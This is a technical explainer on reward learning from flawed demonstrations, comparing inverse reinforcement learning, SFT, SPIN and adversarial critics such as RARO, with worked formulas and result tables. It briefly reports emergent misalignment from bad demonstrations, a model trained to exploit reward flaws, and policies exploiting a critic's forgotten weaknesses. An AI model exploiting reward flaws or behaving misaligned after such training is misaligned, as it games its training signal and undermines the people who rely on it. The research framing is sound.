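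Neither comparison isolates the effect of correctness. LIMA came closer by training a smaller model on 2,000 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, either filtered or unfiltered. Filtering raised the average grade by about half a point on a six-point scale. But the filter selected for length and an impersonal style as well as readers' votes, and ChatGPT did the grading, so some of the gain may reflect ChatGPT's stylistic biases.

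Studies that add known errors show the harm more clearly. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on data with 10% incorrect examples sharply reduced its accuracy and safety. When less than half of the data was correct, the model became "catastrophically unreliable". GPT-4o had scored almost perfectly on these tests before fine-tuning, so its scores could fall much further than they could rise. The result doesn't establish 10% as a general threshold, particularly for weaker models, which have more to learn from the correct examples.

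Bad demonstrations on one subject can make a model behave badly on unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) compares two remedies for harmful demonstrations, including medical ones. At the 25% dose tested, replacing the bad answers in selected examples with good ones reduced the misalignment more than deleting the same examples. The result held for a second starting model and for financial advice, but was narrower for a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward.

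These experiments don't show how much error a learned reward can tolerate, which depends on how the errors arise and whether the inference accounts for them.

### Models of a flawed demonstrator

The simplest formal model gives every demonstrator the same noise level. It uses the earlier formula for the best policy, which multiplies π_ref(y|x) by exp(r(x, y)/β), but β now measures how erratic people are. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and the better one earns one more unit of reward. Demonstrators then choose the better answer 88% of the time if β is 0.5, 73% if β is 1 and 55% if β is 5. They choose it more than half the time however large β gets. The model therefore can't represent a person who chooses the better answer only 30% of the time, and fitting it to that person's answers alone would assign the worse answer a higher reward.

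A more flexible version replaces β with a separate β_k for each demonstrator k but keeps the same reward for everyone. Careful writers get a small β_k and erratic ones a large β_k, which reduces the erratic writers' influence on the result. This works when demonstrators differ in general skill, but specialists would need a separate noise level for each subject. Kim and colleagues use a stated limit on each demonstrator's shortfall instead of noise levels.

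Another model treats the data as a mixture of good demonstrations and corrupted ones:

P(y|x) = (1 − ε) · P_good(y|x) + ε · Q(y|x)

Here ε is the corrupted share, and Q can be any distribution, so it need not favour better answers. It could represent blank submissions, cheating or text pasted from a chatbot. If good demonstrators are right 90% of the time and every corrupted answer is the same wrong one, the right answer stops being the most common when ε passes about 44%. If the corrupted answers all differ, the right answer can remain the most common at a much higher ε.

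Experimenters can deliberately mix corrupted demonstrations with clean ones. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) describes 361 SFT models, one trained on clean data and the rest on data in which 10% to 100% of the examples were corrupted. The corruption affects the reasoning, the final answer or both. Examples with faulty reasoning but a correct final answer are an especially useful test because a verifier that checks only final answers would accept them.

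Systematic bias needs a different formula, because the demonstrators consistently favour something other than the true reward:

P(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp([r(x, y) + b(x, y)]/β)

The symbol ∝ means the probabilities still need rescaling to sum to one, and b is the bias that the demonstrators share. Suppose the correct answer is worth one unit more than a popular misconception, but b adds 1.5 units to the misconception. With β = 1 and a neutral reference model, demonstrators give the correct answer only 38% of the time. The data would look the same if there were no bias and the misconception really were better by half a unit. Demonstrations depend only on the sum r + b, so separating r from b requires outside evidence, such as a verifier or a judge who doesn't share the bias.

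Demonstrators can share a bias because of their instructions rather than ignorance. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Even if every contractor followed the training instructions perfectly, they could all produce answers that scored badly under the evaluation instructions.

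### Pooling a careful writer and a careless one

Suppose a careful writer gives 100 answers, of which 90% are right, and a careless one gives 300, of which 30% are right. The questions are all of one kind, each with one right and one wrong answer, and the reward model can tell the two sorts of answer apart. Each writer contributes 90 right answers, so the pooled data contain 180 out of 400, or 45%. With a neutral reference model and β = 1, the right answer's reward minus the wrong answer's is

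ln(0.45/0.55) ≈ −0.20

The fitted reward is higher for the wrong answer, even though the data include a writer who is nearly always right. As with the earlier misconception, adding more answers in the same proportions would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

The pooled accuracy of 45% also doesn't show how the mistakes arose. It could come from a single writer who is right 45% of the time, or from a dataset in which half of the answers came from a writer who is right 90% of the time and the other half were corrupted and always wrong. Distinguishing these cases requires further information, most obviously a record of who wrote each answer.

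If the developer also knows which writer is careful, using only that writer's answers gives a gap of ln 9, or 2.20, in favour of the right answer. Without that knowledge, the developer could give the two writers equal weight, which makes the average share of right answers 60% and the gap 0.41 in the correct direction. But this works only because there is one writer of each type. If three careless writers had each given 100 answers, equal weighting would bring the average back to 45%.

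Giving each writer a separate noise level works better. If right answers have the higher reward, the model can match the careful writer exactly but can do no better than treat the careless writer's answers as coin tosses. The log-probability of all 400 answers is then about −240. If wrong answers have the higher reward, the model matches the careless writer and treats the careful writer's answers as coin tosses, and the log-probability is about −253. Because the first log-probability is higher, the model correctly prefers the right answers, without needing advance information about which writer is careful. The result would be the same with three careless writers.

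This method also has a limit. Once there are more than about 447 careless answers for every 100 careful ones, explaining the careless answers improves the fit more than explaining the careful ones, and the inferred preference flips. The calculation also assumes that no writer consistently favours worse answers. If the model allows for such writers by letting β_k be negative, it fits the data equally well whichever answer it treats as better.

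A short test with known answers would show which writer is careful, since the careful one should get about nine in ten right and the careless one about three in ten. But the test has to cover the same kind of work as the demonstrations. OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT concentrated on sensitive material, so it could have passed someone who handled political topics well but made careless mistakes in arithmetic.

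## Can a learned reward do better than copying?

SFT fits a model directly to the demonstrations, while IRL first fits a reward to them and then trains the model on that reward. In the ideal case both methods produce the same model, yet many experiments have found that learning a reward first helps. The reason matters because only some of the possible causes of this gain would still apply if the demonstrations were poor.

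### Why the two methods should agree

The usual form of IRL for language models looks for the reward whose best policy gives the demonstrations the highest probability. Let π_r stand for the best policy under reward r and the KL penalty. Taking logarithms of the earlier formula for that policy gives

log π_r(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

If r can be any function, every policy π is the best policy under the reward β log(π/π_ref). Searching over all rewards is therefore also searching over all policies, as SFT does. Both searches maximise the probability of the demonstrations, so they end at the same policy, and the recovered reward is the earlier log-ratio, β log(π/π_ref), with the SFT model as π.

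Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a similar equivalence for preference data in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They also point out that processing data cannot add information to it, so a reward model contains no information about quality beyond what was in its training data and pre-training. Scoring newly sampled answers with the reward model adds no information either.

Changing the reward affects log π_r through two terms: the reward of the demonstrated answer, and log Z(x), which depends on the rewards of all possible answers. The gradient of log Z(x) is the average gradient of r over answers sampled from π_r, divided by β. Because log Z(x) is subtracted, the update raises the reward on demonstrations and lowers it on the model's own answers. This is the same update that IRL used on reasoning traces.

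In the earlier two-answer example, the demonstrators write A half the time and the reference model writes it 20% of the time. With β = 1 and both rewards starting at zero, the gradient for A's reward is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and for B's it is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. As A's reward rises relative to B's, the policy writes A more often and the gradients shrink. They reach zero when A's reward exceeds B's by ln 4, at which point the policy writes A half the time.

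If the reward is β log(π/π_ref), this update averages to the SFT gradient, although it seems to add a comparison between demonstrations and weaker answers. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, called it remarkable that such a comparison emerges from data containing only demonstrations. But the part of the update that comes from the model's own answers averages exactly zero, because probabilities sum to one and any increase for some answers has to come out of others.

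Any gain must therefore come from something the ideal case leaves out. Li and colleagues give a small example in which limiting the reward changes the result. The reference model gives three answers equal probability, and the only demonstration is the third. SFT moves all of the probability to that answer. If the reward must lie between 0 and 2, and β = 1, IRL can raise the third answer's probability to only 79%, leaving just under 11% for each of the others. The limit reduces the harm from a mistaken demonstration, but it equally reduces the benefit of a good one.

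### Errors that build up over an answer

A long-standing argument against copying is that it may not teach a model to recover from its own mistakes. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each token, and every token from the mistake onwards is bad. On average, a 100-token answer contains 4.9 bad tokens and a 200-token answer contains 18.8, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of bad tokens. If the model could recover immediately, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. IRL might teach the model to recover because it trains the model on its own answers, including the mistakes.

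The recovery argument applies less clearly to text. A driver who drifts out of a lane can steer back, but a language model can only add tokens to what it has already written. Swamy and colleagues doubt the argument for this reason. A model can still correct itself in words, as the Countdown model did when it abandoned a failed combination. That is enough when only the final answer counts, but a bad sentence in a summary or a poem remains part of the finished text.

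Theorists have also revised the argument. The 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues cites both the older analysis, in which the error from copying grows with the square of the length, and a newer result that a policy which exactly minimises the SFT loss has guarantees that do not worsen with length. Training a neural network rarely reaches an exact minimum, and Zeng and colleagues know of no study of how much the remaining error matters.

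In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether the model's own answers help, by comparing a version of their method that used only the demonstrations with one that also sampled from the model. On school mathematics problems, sampling barely improved accuracy but made the answers considerably more varied. They too suggest that the difference in accuracy was small because the model cannot undo its mistakes. But IRL's advantage over SFT was larger on datasets with longer answers, as it should be if errors build up.

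### Spreading out or concentrating

Copying can also go wrong when a model cannot match the demonstrators exactly. SFT minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(demonstrators ‖ model), which heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to anything the demonstrators often write. The reverse KL divergence, KL(model ‖ demonstrators), heavily penalises a model for writing things the demonstrators rarely write.

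Suppose that the demonstrators answer a question in one of two sensible ways, 49% of the time each, and give a muddled mixture of the two 2% of the time. A limited model has to choose between two policies:

| Policy (sensible, muddled, sensible) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Spread out: 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Concentrate: 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.80 | 0.48 |

Forward KL favours the spread-out policy, which produces the muddled answer a third of the time, while reverse KL favours a policy that concentrates on one sensible answer and rarely produces the other.

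IRL fits the reward by minimising forward KL divergence, and Swamy and colleagues prove that the reinforcement-learning step then minimises the reverse KL divergence to the ideal policy for that reward. The direction makes no difference if the model can match the ideal policy, but otherwise the reinforcement-learning step tends to concentrate probability on some of the outputs that policy favours.

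When demonstrations are flawed, concentrating on the most common answer helps if people make different mistakes but hurts if they make the same ones, as in the earlier example of people who are right 45% of the time.

The available experiments don't suggest that concentration explains much of IRL's advantage. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that their IRL models gave more varied answers than SFT models of similar accuracy. Lowering the sampling temperature can concentrate an SFT model's output on the most likely tokens without any reward, but in the same experiments, larger models still did better with IRL than with SFT at low temperatures.

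### Is a reward easier to learn than a policy?

Ng and Russell originally argued for IRL on the grounds that a reward often describes a task more briefly than a policy does. In a maze, the reward can be "reach the exit without going through a wall", whereas a policy needs a direction for every square. A few successful routes might be enough to learn the reward, but learning the policy directly requires examples that cover the whole maze.

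Swamy and colleagues think this accounts for much of the benefit of reinforcement learning in fine-tuning. Developers usually build the reward model from the same kind of network as the policy, so in principle it can represent equally complicated functions. But neural networks usually need fewer examples to learn simple functions. If a simple reward fits the data, training will probably find one, and reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are good under some simple reward. SFT has no such restriction, so it searches a larger set of policies, even though the equivalence proof still holds.

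Their experiments used preference data rather than demonstrations. Pythia models summarised Reddit posts, people supplied the labels, and GPT-4o judged the results. The baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. For the two-stage version, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, sampled 25 answers to each prompt, and ran DPO again on the answers it ranked highest and lowest. The two-stage version won more comparisons with the same number of training steps. It even improved a model that had already finished DPO, without new human labels.

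They then tried to rule out other explanations. Nearly tripling the data with extra prompts made almost no difference, which suggests the benefit didn't come simply from having more samples. The gain also remained when every training answer came from a single model, which is evidence against the idea that reward models were learning better from varied data. Reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as larger ones, which suggests that judging a summary is easier than writing one.

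The most direct tests removed the difference in difficulty. When the model had to write two-word summaries, the two-stage method's advantage shrank to about one percentage point. It vanished when summaries were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with one particular human summary, so a reward model would have to memorise the human summary of every post. Both results fit the hypothesis, but neither is conclusive. Shorter answers also leave less room for errors to build up, and the reward model in the ROUGE-L test may have learned too little to be useful. In another test, the two-stage method's advantage stayed at 10 to 12 points as the researchers varied the amount of data. The hypothesis implies that the advantage should disappear with enough data, so the full dataset was presumably still too small.

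IRL's large gains over SFT in Countdown and ALFWorld are also consistent with this idea, since success in both games is much easier to recognise than to achieve. But a simple reward can be wrong. If many annotators share an easily described flaw, such as leaving DISTINCT out of their database queries, a reward that favours the flaw is also simple.

### Learning the reward inside the policy

A developer can avoid training a separate reward model by scoring answers with the policy's own log-ratio. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced an early and influential method of this kind, called SPIN. Each round has three steps:

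1. The current model, π_old, answers the prompts in the demonstration set.
2. The developer pairs each demonstration with the model's answer to the same prompt.
3. Training adjusts a new copy of the model so that log(π/π_old) is higher for the demonstration than for the model's answer.

The new copy then becomes π_old for the next round.

The old answers stay fixed while the model changes, so their effect no longer averages out to zero. With a loss that simply rewards a larger gap, the model in the two-answer example would move from writing A 20% of the time towards writing it always, well past the demonstrators' 50%. Chen and colleagues avoid this runaway with a logistic loss, which gains less and less as the gap widens:

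loss = log(1 + exp(−gap)), where gap = β log[π(y)/π_old(y)] − β log[π(y′)/π_old(y′)]

Here y is the demonstration and y′ is the old model's answer. In the same example with β = 1, one round of ideal training takes the model from 20% to exactly 50%. With β = 0.5, it overshoots to 80%, and the next round takes it back to 20%. Real training usually stops well short of this ideal, but even ideal training need not bring the model steadily closer to the demonstrators over repeated rounds.

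Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN's training converges only when the model's distribution of answers equals the demonstrators'. SPIN therefore has the same target as SFT, and any gain must come from getting closer to it. Chen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned with SFT on UltraChat, a collection of dialogues, and reused 50,000 of those dialogues. Further SFT either did not improve the model or made it worse. SPIN raised the model's average score on six standard tests from 58.14 to 63.16, and its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, from 5.94 to 6.78.

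The SPIN paper describes its demonstrations as human-annotated, but according to Zeng and colleagues' tutorial, UltraChat's creators generated the dataset with "Turbo APIs", so OpenAI's models wrote the answers. SPIN's best-known result is therefore about imitating a stronger chatbot rather than people.

Li and colleagues developed IRFT, a method that includes SPIN as a special case and lets the developer choose how often the model generates new answers. On the same 7-billion-parameter model, the average score rose from 59.48 to 61.02 with two rounds of SPIN and to 61.03 with the best IRFT setting. Generating answers more often did not reliably help, and one setting reached only 59.85. On a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the best setting raised the average from 37.27 to 37.69. These gains are much smaller than the five points that Chen and colleagues reported.

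Wulfmeier and colleagues also keep the reward inside the policy, but their main method does not need the model's own answers at all. They adapted inverse soft Q-learning, an algorithm from robotics and control, and showed that it amounts to SFT with one extra term. For each token a in a demonstration, the loss is

−log π(a|s) + λ · [V(s) + log π(a|s) − γV(s′)]²

where s is the text so far, s′ is the text with a added, V estimates the reward still to come, and γ discounts later rewards. The first term is ordinary SFT. The bracket is the token's implied reward, so the extra term discourages extreme rewards, and λ sets its strength. If V falls from 2 to 1.5 and γ = 1, the extra term is zero when the token's probability is about 61%. Pushing the probability towards 100% then costs something, unless the network adjusts V as well.

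They fine-tuned T5 and PaLM 2 models on summaries, mathematics solutions and translations, most of them written by people. Compared with SFT, the method brought small improvements in task scores and larger ones in variety. On the smallest sets of news summaries, SFT began to overfit and its scores fell, while the IRL models' scores held up. On the smallest model, an IRL update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for SFT. Sampling a batch of answers would have added another 443 milliseconds.

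The researchers also checked whether the implied rewards ranked answers in the same order as standard task scores. These rewards came from a version of the method that mixed in some of the model's own answers. They measured the agreement with rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship.

| Task and score | IRL reward | SFT log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, word overlap with reference (ROUGE-1) | 0.64 | −0.05 |
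| Translation, overlap with reference (BLEU) | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Mathematics, correct answer (using a calculator) | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The rewards contain more information than the SFT model's log-probabilities. But ROUGE and BLEU measure resemblance to a human answer, which may itself be poor. Only the mathematics score measures correctness, and the rewards correlate weakly with it. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest this is because accuracy depends on a single number at the end of a long solution.

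### Learning the reward separately

Using a separate reward model takes more memory and computation, but Swamy and colleagues' results suggest it could also be more accurate. When they restricted a reward model's score to a sum of token log-probabilities, as in SPIN, the model predicted people's preferences less accurately than an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs.

Li and colleagues' other method, RFT, trains a separate reward model with the gradient derived above, then trains the policy on its scores. In principle the two steps alternate, but the researchers ran each once. In one test, they trained only on the preferred answers from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of paired chatbot answers in which people had marked a preference. On new pairs, the SFT model gave higher log-probability on average to the rejected answers, while the models trained with RFT and IRFT gave it to the preferred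 ones. Longer answers tend to have lower log-probabilities, so length differences could explain part of this result.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, repeated the two steps. In each iteration, they trained a reward model to score demonstrations above the current policy's answers, then used reinforcement learning to improve the policy. (How well such a reward captures quality is a separate problem, which also affects trained critics.) In their first experiment, a 6.9-billion-parameter model already trained on human preferences wrote 10,000 summaries of Reddit posts as demonstrations for a 1-billion-parameter student. GPT-4o preferred the student's summaries to the demonstrator's in 24% of comparisons after SFT and 33% after IRL, so the student improved but still usually lost.

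Their second experiment used UltraChat and included SPIN as a baseline. This experiment and the two 2024 studies give three sets of averages on the same six kinds of test. The starting models and test settings differ slightly, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Experiment | Starting model | SPIN, last round | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 58.14 | 63.16 | none |
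| Li and colleagues | 59.48 | 61.02 | 61.03 (IRFT) |
| Zeng and colleagues, 2025 | 60.03 | 59.84 | 62.76 (separate reward model) |

SPIN did much worse here than in Chen and colleagues' own tests. Its MT-Bench score rose from 5.37 to 6.16 in the first round and then fell to 3.29 in the second, while the model with a separate reward reached 6.60. This run shows that SPIN's early gains depend on the details of training, but it doesn't prove that SPIN is unreliable, since a different learning rate or β might have prevented the drop. The 2026 tutorial still uses these UltraChat results as its main numerical evidence for learning rewards from demonstrations alone.

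The rewards differed even more. RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, so random guessing would get about 50%. The separate reward model averaged 69.8%, compared with 55.9% for the starting model and 38.9% for SPIN's log-ratio. UltraChat's demonstrations made the separate reward model much better at judging ordinary conversation, but lowered its accuracy on pairs that test safety to 48.9%, about chance, from 62.2% for the starting model.

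In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) applied Li and colleagues' approach to safety. Their method, DR-IRL, uses demonstrations written by the language model itself. They prompted the model to respond to 1,000 harmful requests in each of seven categories with a few brief reasoning steps and a refusal. They trained a reward model for each category, then fine-tuned the language model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. DR-IRL also scales each update according to how much the model's answer differs from the demonstration and how clearly the reward model separates the two.

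The table shows scores on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests in disguise, where higher is better.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.405 | 0.381 |
| SFT | 0.470 | 0.495 |
| GRPO with a conventional reward | 0.811 | 0.516 |
| GRPO with IRL rewards | 0.892 | 0.596 |
| GRPO with IRL rewards and scaling (DR-IRL) | 0.936 | 0.880 |

Switching to IRL rewards added about 0.08 for both models. For Qwen, the scaling added 0.28, so most of DR-IRL's advantage there did not come from the learned reward. The difference between the SFT and IRL rows also does not isolate what a reward adds to copying, because the training data differed. Cheng and colleagues trained the baselines on a mixture of existing preference datasets, and only the IRL methods used the new refusals.

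### Demonstration quality

None of these experiments trained IRL on better and worse versions of the same demonstrations. Most of the researchers assumed the demonstrations were good. Zeng and colleagues write in their tutorial that treating every demonstration as better than the model's answer is reasonable "under the assumption that expert data are of high quality".

An example from Chen and colleagues shows the effect of the assumption. The prompt is a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The answer in the demonstration is that buses have historically been the most popular choice, with a caveat about the lack of current data. The model's answer is that 55% use cars. SPIN trains the model to favour the bus answer, and would do so whichever answer was true, because it never checks the facts.

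More data doesn't remove the problem. In their 2025 paper, Zeng and colleagues prove that, as demonstrations are added, the objective computed from them approaches the one that unlimited demonstrations would give. The error bound halves each time the number of demonstrations quadruples. The guarantee concerns matching the demonstrator, however good or bad the demonstrator is. Wulfmeier and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations but not their quality. Their methods' resistance to overfitting might also limit the influence of isolated mistakes, but they didn't test this by adding mistakes to the demonstrations.

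Li and colleagues come closest to a test, and claim in their abstract that their algorithms are robust to low-quality data. They started with a 1.4-billion-parameter model that had been through SFT on about 160,000 preferred answers from Anthropic-HH, and used an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model to select the 10,000 best of those answers. They then trained the model further on the selected answers, using either RFT or more SFT. RFT produced higher-scoring answers than the starting model or the one given more SFT. But RFT started from a model trained on all the answers and learned its reward only from the best ones, so the comparison doesn't show how it would cope with the worst. The same reward model also graded the results, so its biases could have influenced both the choice of demonstrations and the final scores.

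## How does a critic turn demonstrations into a reward?

A reward can also come from a classifier. In adversarial imitation, this classifier, called the critic, learns to estimate whether an answer is a demonstration or was written by the current model. The model earns reward for answers that the critic rates as likely demonstrations. The critic trains on the demonstrations and the model's latest answers, then the model trains on the critic's scores, and the cycle repeats. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, developed the approach for control tasks such as simulated walking. They drew on generative adversarial networks, in which a model learns to produce realistic images by training against a classifier that tries to tell real images from generated ones.

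### From a probability to a reward

Suppose demonstrators give a particular answer to a prompt with probability 0.03 and the model gives it with probability 0.01. Among 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 model answers, it would appear about 300 times in the first group and 100 times in the second. A copy picked at random from these 400 is a demonstration with probability 0.75, and that is what an ideal critic outputs. In general,

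D(x, y) = p_demo(y|x) / [p_demo(y|x) + p_model(y|x)]

The critic's output converts to a reward as follows:

log D − log(1 − D) = log [p_demo(y|x) / p_model(y|x)]

In the example, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.10. It is positive because the demonstrators give this answer more often than the model does. If the model's probability rose to 0.03, the reward would fall to zero, and at 0.06 it would be −0.69. The critic only has to sort examples, without calculating either probability. With one demonstration per prompt, however, it must generalise heavily from other prompts.

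This log-ratio is the reward in Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Other methods convert D differently:

| Reward | D = 0.5 | D = 0.75 | D = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D itself | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| −log(1 − D), as in Ho and Ermon | 0.69 | 1.39 | 6.91 |
| log D − log(1 − D), as in Fu and colleagues | 0 | 1.10 | 6.91 |

All three rewards rise with D, but the logarithms become very large in magnitude when D is close to 0 or 1, so a single confident mistake by the critic can dominate an update. Several language-model methods therefore use D itself or cap the reward.

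Classical IRL runs reinforcement learning again for every candidate reward, which takes a lot of computation. Ho and Ermon wanted to avoid this. They proved that IRL followed by reinforcement learning finds a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the demonstrator's, so an algorithm can try to match the occupancy measures directly. Their critic measures closeness by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which sums each distribution's KL divergence from the average of the two and is zero only when they are identical.

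Adversarial imitation was tested on nine simulated control tasks. The demonstrators were policies trained on each task's true cost function, which was also used to score the results. On a simulated humanoid, adversarial imitation matched the demonstrator with every amount of data tested, while direct copying never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance. On a task called Reacher, direct copying needed fewer demonstrations than adversarial imitation. Adversarial imitation also took about as many trials in the simulator as training the demonstrator had.

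### The reward fades as the model catches up

In the earlier two-answer example, the demonstrators write A half the time and the model starts out writing it 20% of the time. An ideal critic at first gives the same rewards as the log-ratio formula, 0.92 for A and −0.47 for B, because the model hasn't yet moved away from the reference model. With β = 1, ideal training on these rewards brings the model to writing A 50% of the time. A newly trained critic then outputs 0.5 for both answers, so both rewards are zero.

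The model needs no further guidance at that point, but the final critic is useless to a developer who wants to keep the reward for later use. Fu and colleagues therefore argue that Ho and Ermon's critic is unsuitable as a reward function. With the contrastive gradient from the previous section, updates also shrink to zero when the model matches the demonstrators, but A's reward stays ln 4 higher than B's.

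A KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point also keeps part of the gap from closing. If the penalty has weight β and is always measured against the original reference model, training with an ideal log-ratio critic shrinks the gap to β/(1 + β) of its original size. With β = 1, the model ends up writing A a third of the time, and the gap is half its original size of ln 4. With β = 0.001, the model almost matches the demonstrators, and about a thousandth of the gap is left.

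Fu and colleagues changed the critic's form to keep the reward from disappearing. In terms of whole answers, their critic is

D = exp(f(x, y)) / [exp(f(x, y)) + π(y|x)]

The algorithm takes π(y|x) from the model and trains only f. When the model matches the demonstrators, D is still 0.5, but f equals log p_demo(y|x). Subtracting log π_ref(y|x) from f then recovers the ln 4 gap.

This remedy is less useful for language models for two reasons. First, when a model reasons before answering, π(y|x) is a sum over all possible reasoning traces, which is infeasible to compute. Second, Fu and colleagues found that f could just encode the demonstrator's policy and fail when the environment changed, so they separated out a reward that depends only on the current state. In text, each state contains every token that led to it, so a reward on states can represent any reward on actions, and the restriction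 has no effect. The language-model methods below all use a critic without this special form.

### The target includes the errors

A model trained to match the demonstrators also learns their mistakes. Suppose the demonstrators answer a kind of question correctly 45% of the time and all make the same mistake otherwise, while the model is right 60% of the time. An ideal critic gives the right answer a reward of ln(0.45/0.60), or −0.29, and the wrong answer ln(0.55/0.40), or 0.32. Training on these rewards makes the model less accurate, even though the critic classifies the answers as well as possible.

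A critic that is updated to keep pace with the model limits the damage, because it stops rewarding the wrong answer once the model gives it as often as the demonstrators do. With a fixed reward, reinforcement learning can make the model repeat a misconception far more often than the demonstrators do, as in the earlier example.

Real critics differ from this ideal. They have limited capacity, are trained on few examples per prompt, and usually start as language models with prior knowledge. Whether they reward the demonstrators' errors depends partly on that knowledge and on what they are trained to distinguish.

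### RARO compares answers in pairs

The Countdown experiment described earlier used RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), an adversarial method from Cai and colleagues. Its critic is a language model that reasons before giving a verdict. In the first design, the critic read one answer at a time and labelled it as either a demonstration or the output of the model being trained. As that model improved, the labels became nearly random, which made its reward noisy and training unstable.

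RARO instead shows the critic a demonstration and a model answer to the same prompt, in either order, and allows it to call a tie. On Countdown and DeepMath, a collection of harder mathematics problems, the rewards were:

| Verdict | Critic's reward | Model's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstration is better | 1 | 0 |
| The model's answer is better | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

To maximise its reward, the critic should call a tie whenever its chance of picking out the demonstration is below 55%. If the two answers are indistinguishable, that chance is 50%, so the critic should always call a tie, and every model answer earns 0.6. The reward is as flat as in the ideal theory but no longer jumps between 0 and 1 at random. In practice, the critic settled at calling ties about 70% of the time.

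One network plays both roles, which saves memory. Half of the critic's training pairs come from a replay buffer, a store of the model's answers from earlier in training. Without it, the critic forgets old weaknesses and the model returns to exploiting them. Cai and colleagues removed each component in turn and retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% |
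| Separate networks for model and critic | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic does not reason first | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

Removing either reasoning or the replay buffer eliminated RARO's advantage over SFT, which reached 35.7%. Without reasoning, the critic called every pair a tie, so the model had nothing to learn from. Without the replay buffer, the critic's reward began to fluctuate after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually called only ties. Each accuracy has a standard deviation of nearly 2 points, so the benefit of sharing one network could be due to chance.

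RARO's lead over the alternatives grew with the size of the model. These are the DeepMath results, on 635 test problems:

| Training method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 39.4% | 44.2% |
| SFT on the demonstrated answers | 35.7% | 39.0% | 42.3% |
| Reward traces that make the demonstrated answer more probable | 37.7% | 43.1% | 49.3% |
| RARO | 41.3% | 49.1% | 57.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 50.9% | 55.8% | 66.2% |

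SFT made the 7-billion-parameter model slightly worse, so RARO's 15-point lead over SFT overstates its benefit. Its 8-point lead over the best alternative without a verifier is a better measure. RARO also trailed training with a verifier by about 9 points on DeepMath, compared with 3 on Countdown. Checking a DeepMath answer can require solving the problem from scratch, whereas a Countdown answer can be checked with simple arithmetic.

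The demonstrations for both mathematical tasks were good. GPT-5 wrote those for Countdown, and Cai and colleagues discarded every puzzle it failed to solve. For DeepMath, they used the dataset's reference answers and discarded its example reasoning. The poetry demonstrations were about 40,000 human poems from the Poetry Foundation's collection. GPT-5 wrote prompts to fit these poems afterwards, so the 7-billion-parameter model's 25.0% win rate against them was harder to achieve than it may look.

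In mathematics, RARO's reward comes partly from ability the critic already had, as well as from demonstrations. The critic's instructions are to decide which answer is correct, not which one is the demonstration. In a published example, the critic solved a double integral itself, got π and chose the answer that matched. If a demonstration were wrong, this ability would incline the critic towards a correct answer from the model, but training would penalise the critic for choosing it. The experiments don't show which influence would be stronger.

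That ability may also explain why the critic remained useful after training. Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and used the critic to run a knockout tournament between them. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. The same procedure left the win rate for poems at 25.0%, although the average score GPT-5 gave them rose from 77.3 to 79.2 out of 100. During the poetry training, the rewards of both the model and the critic oscillated. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the critic may prefer very different answers at different stages of training, so a developer can't assume that the critic from any one stage represents the demonstrators' standard.

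RARO takes longer than training with a verifier. Each step took 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath. On Countdown, RARO also needed more steps to reach similar accuracy, because the critic had to learn before its rewards could help train the model.

### A larger critic with a simpler job

More recent results suggest that some of RARO's components compensate for a weak critic. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) returns to a critic that reads one answer at a time. The critic does no reasoning and outputs a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The model's reward is the probability that the critic assigns to A. The critic is a separate network, so it can be much larger than the model it trains. If the critic becomes too accurate too soon, the algorithm skips some of the critic's updates so that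 the rewards stay informative.

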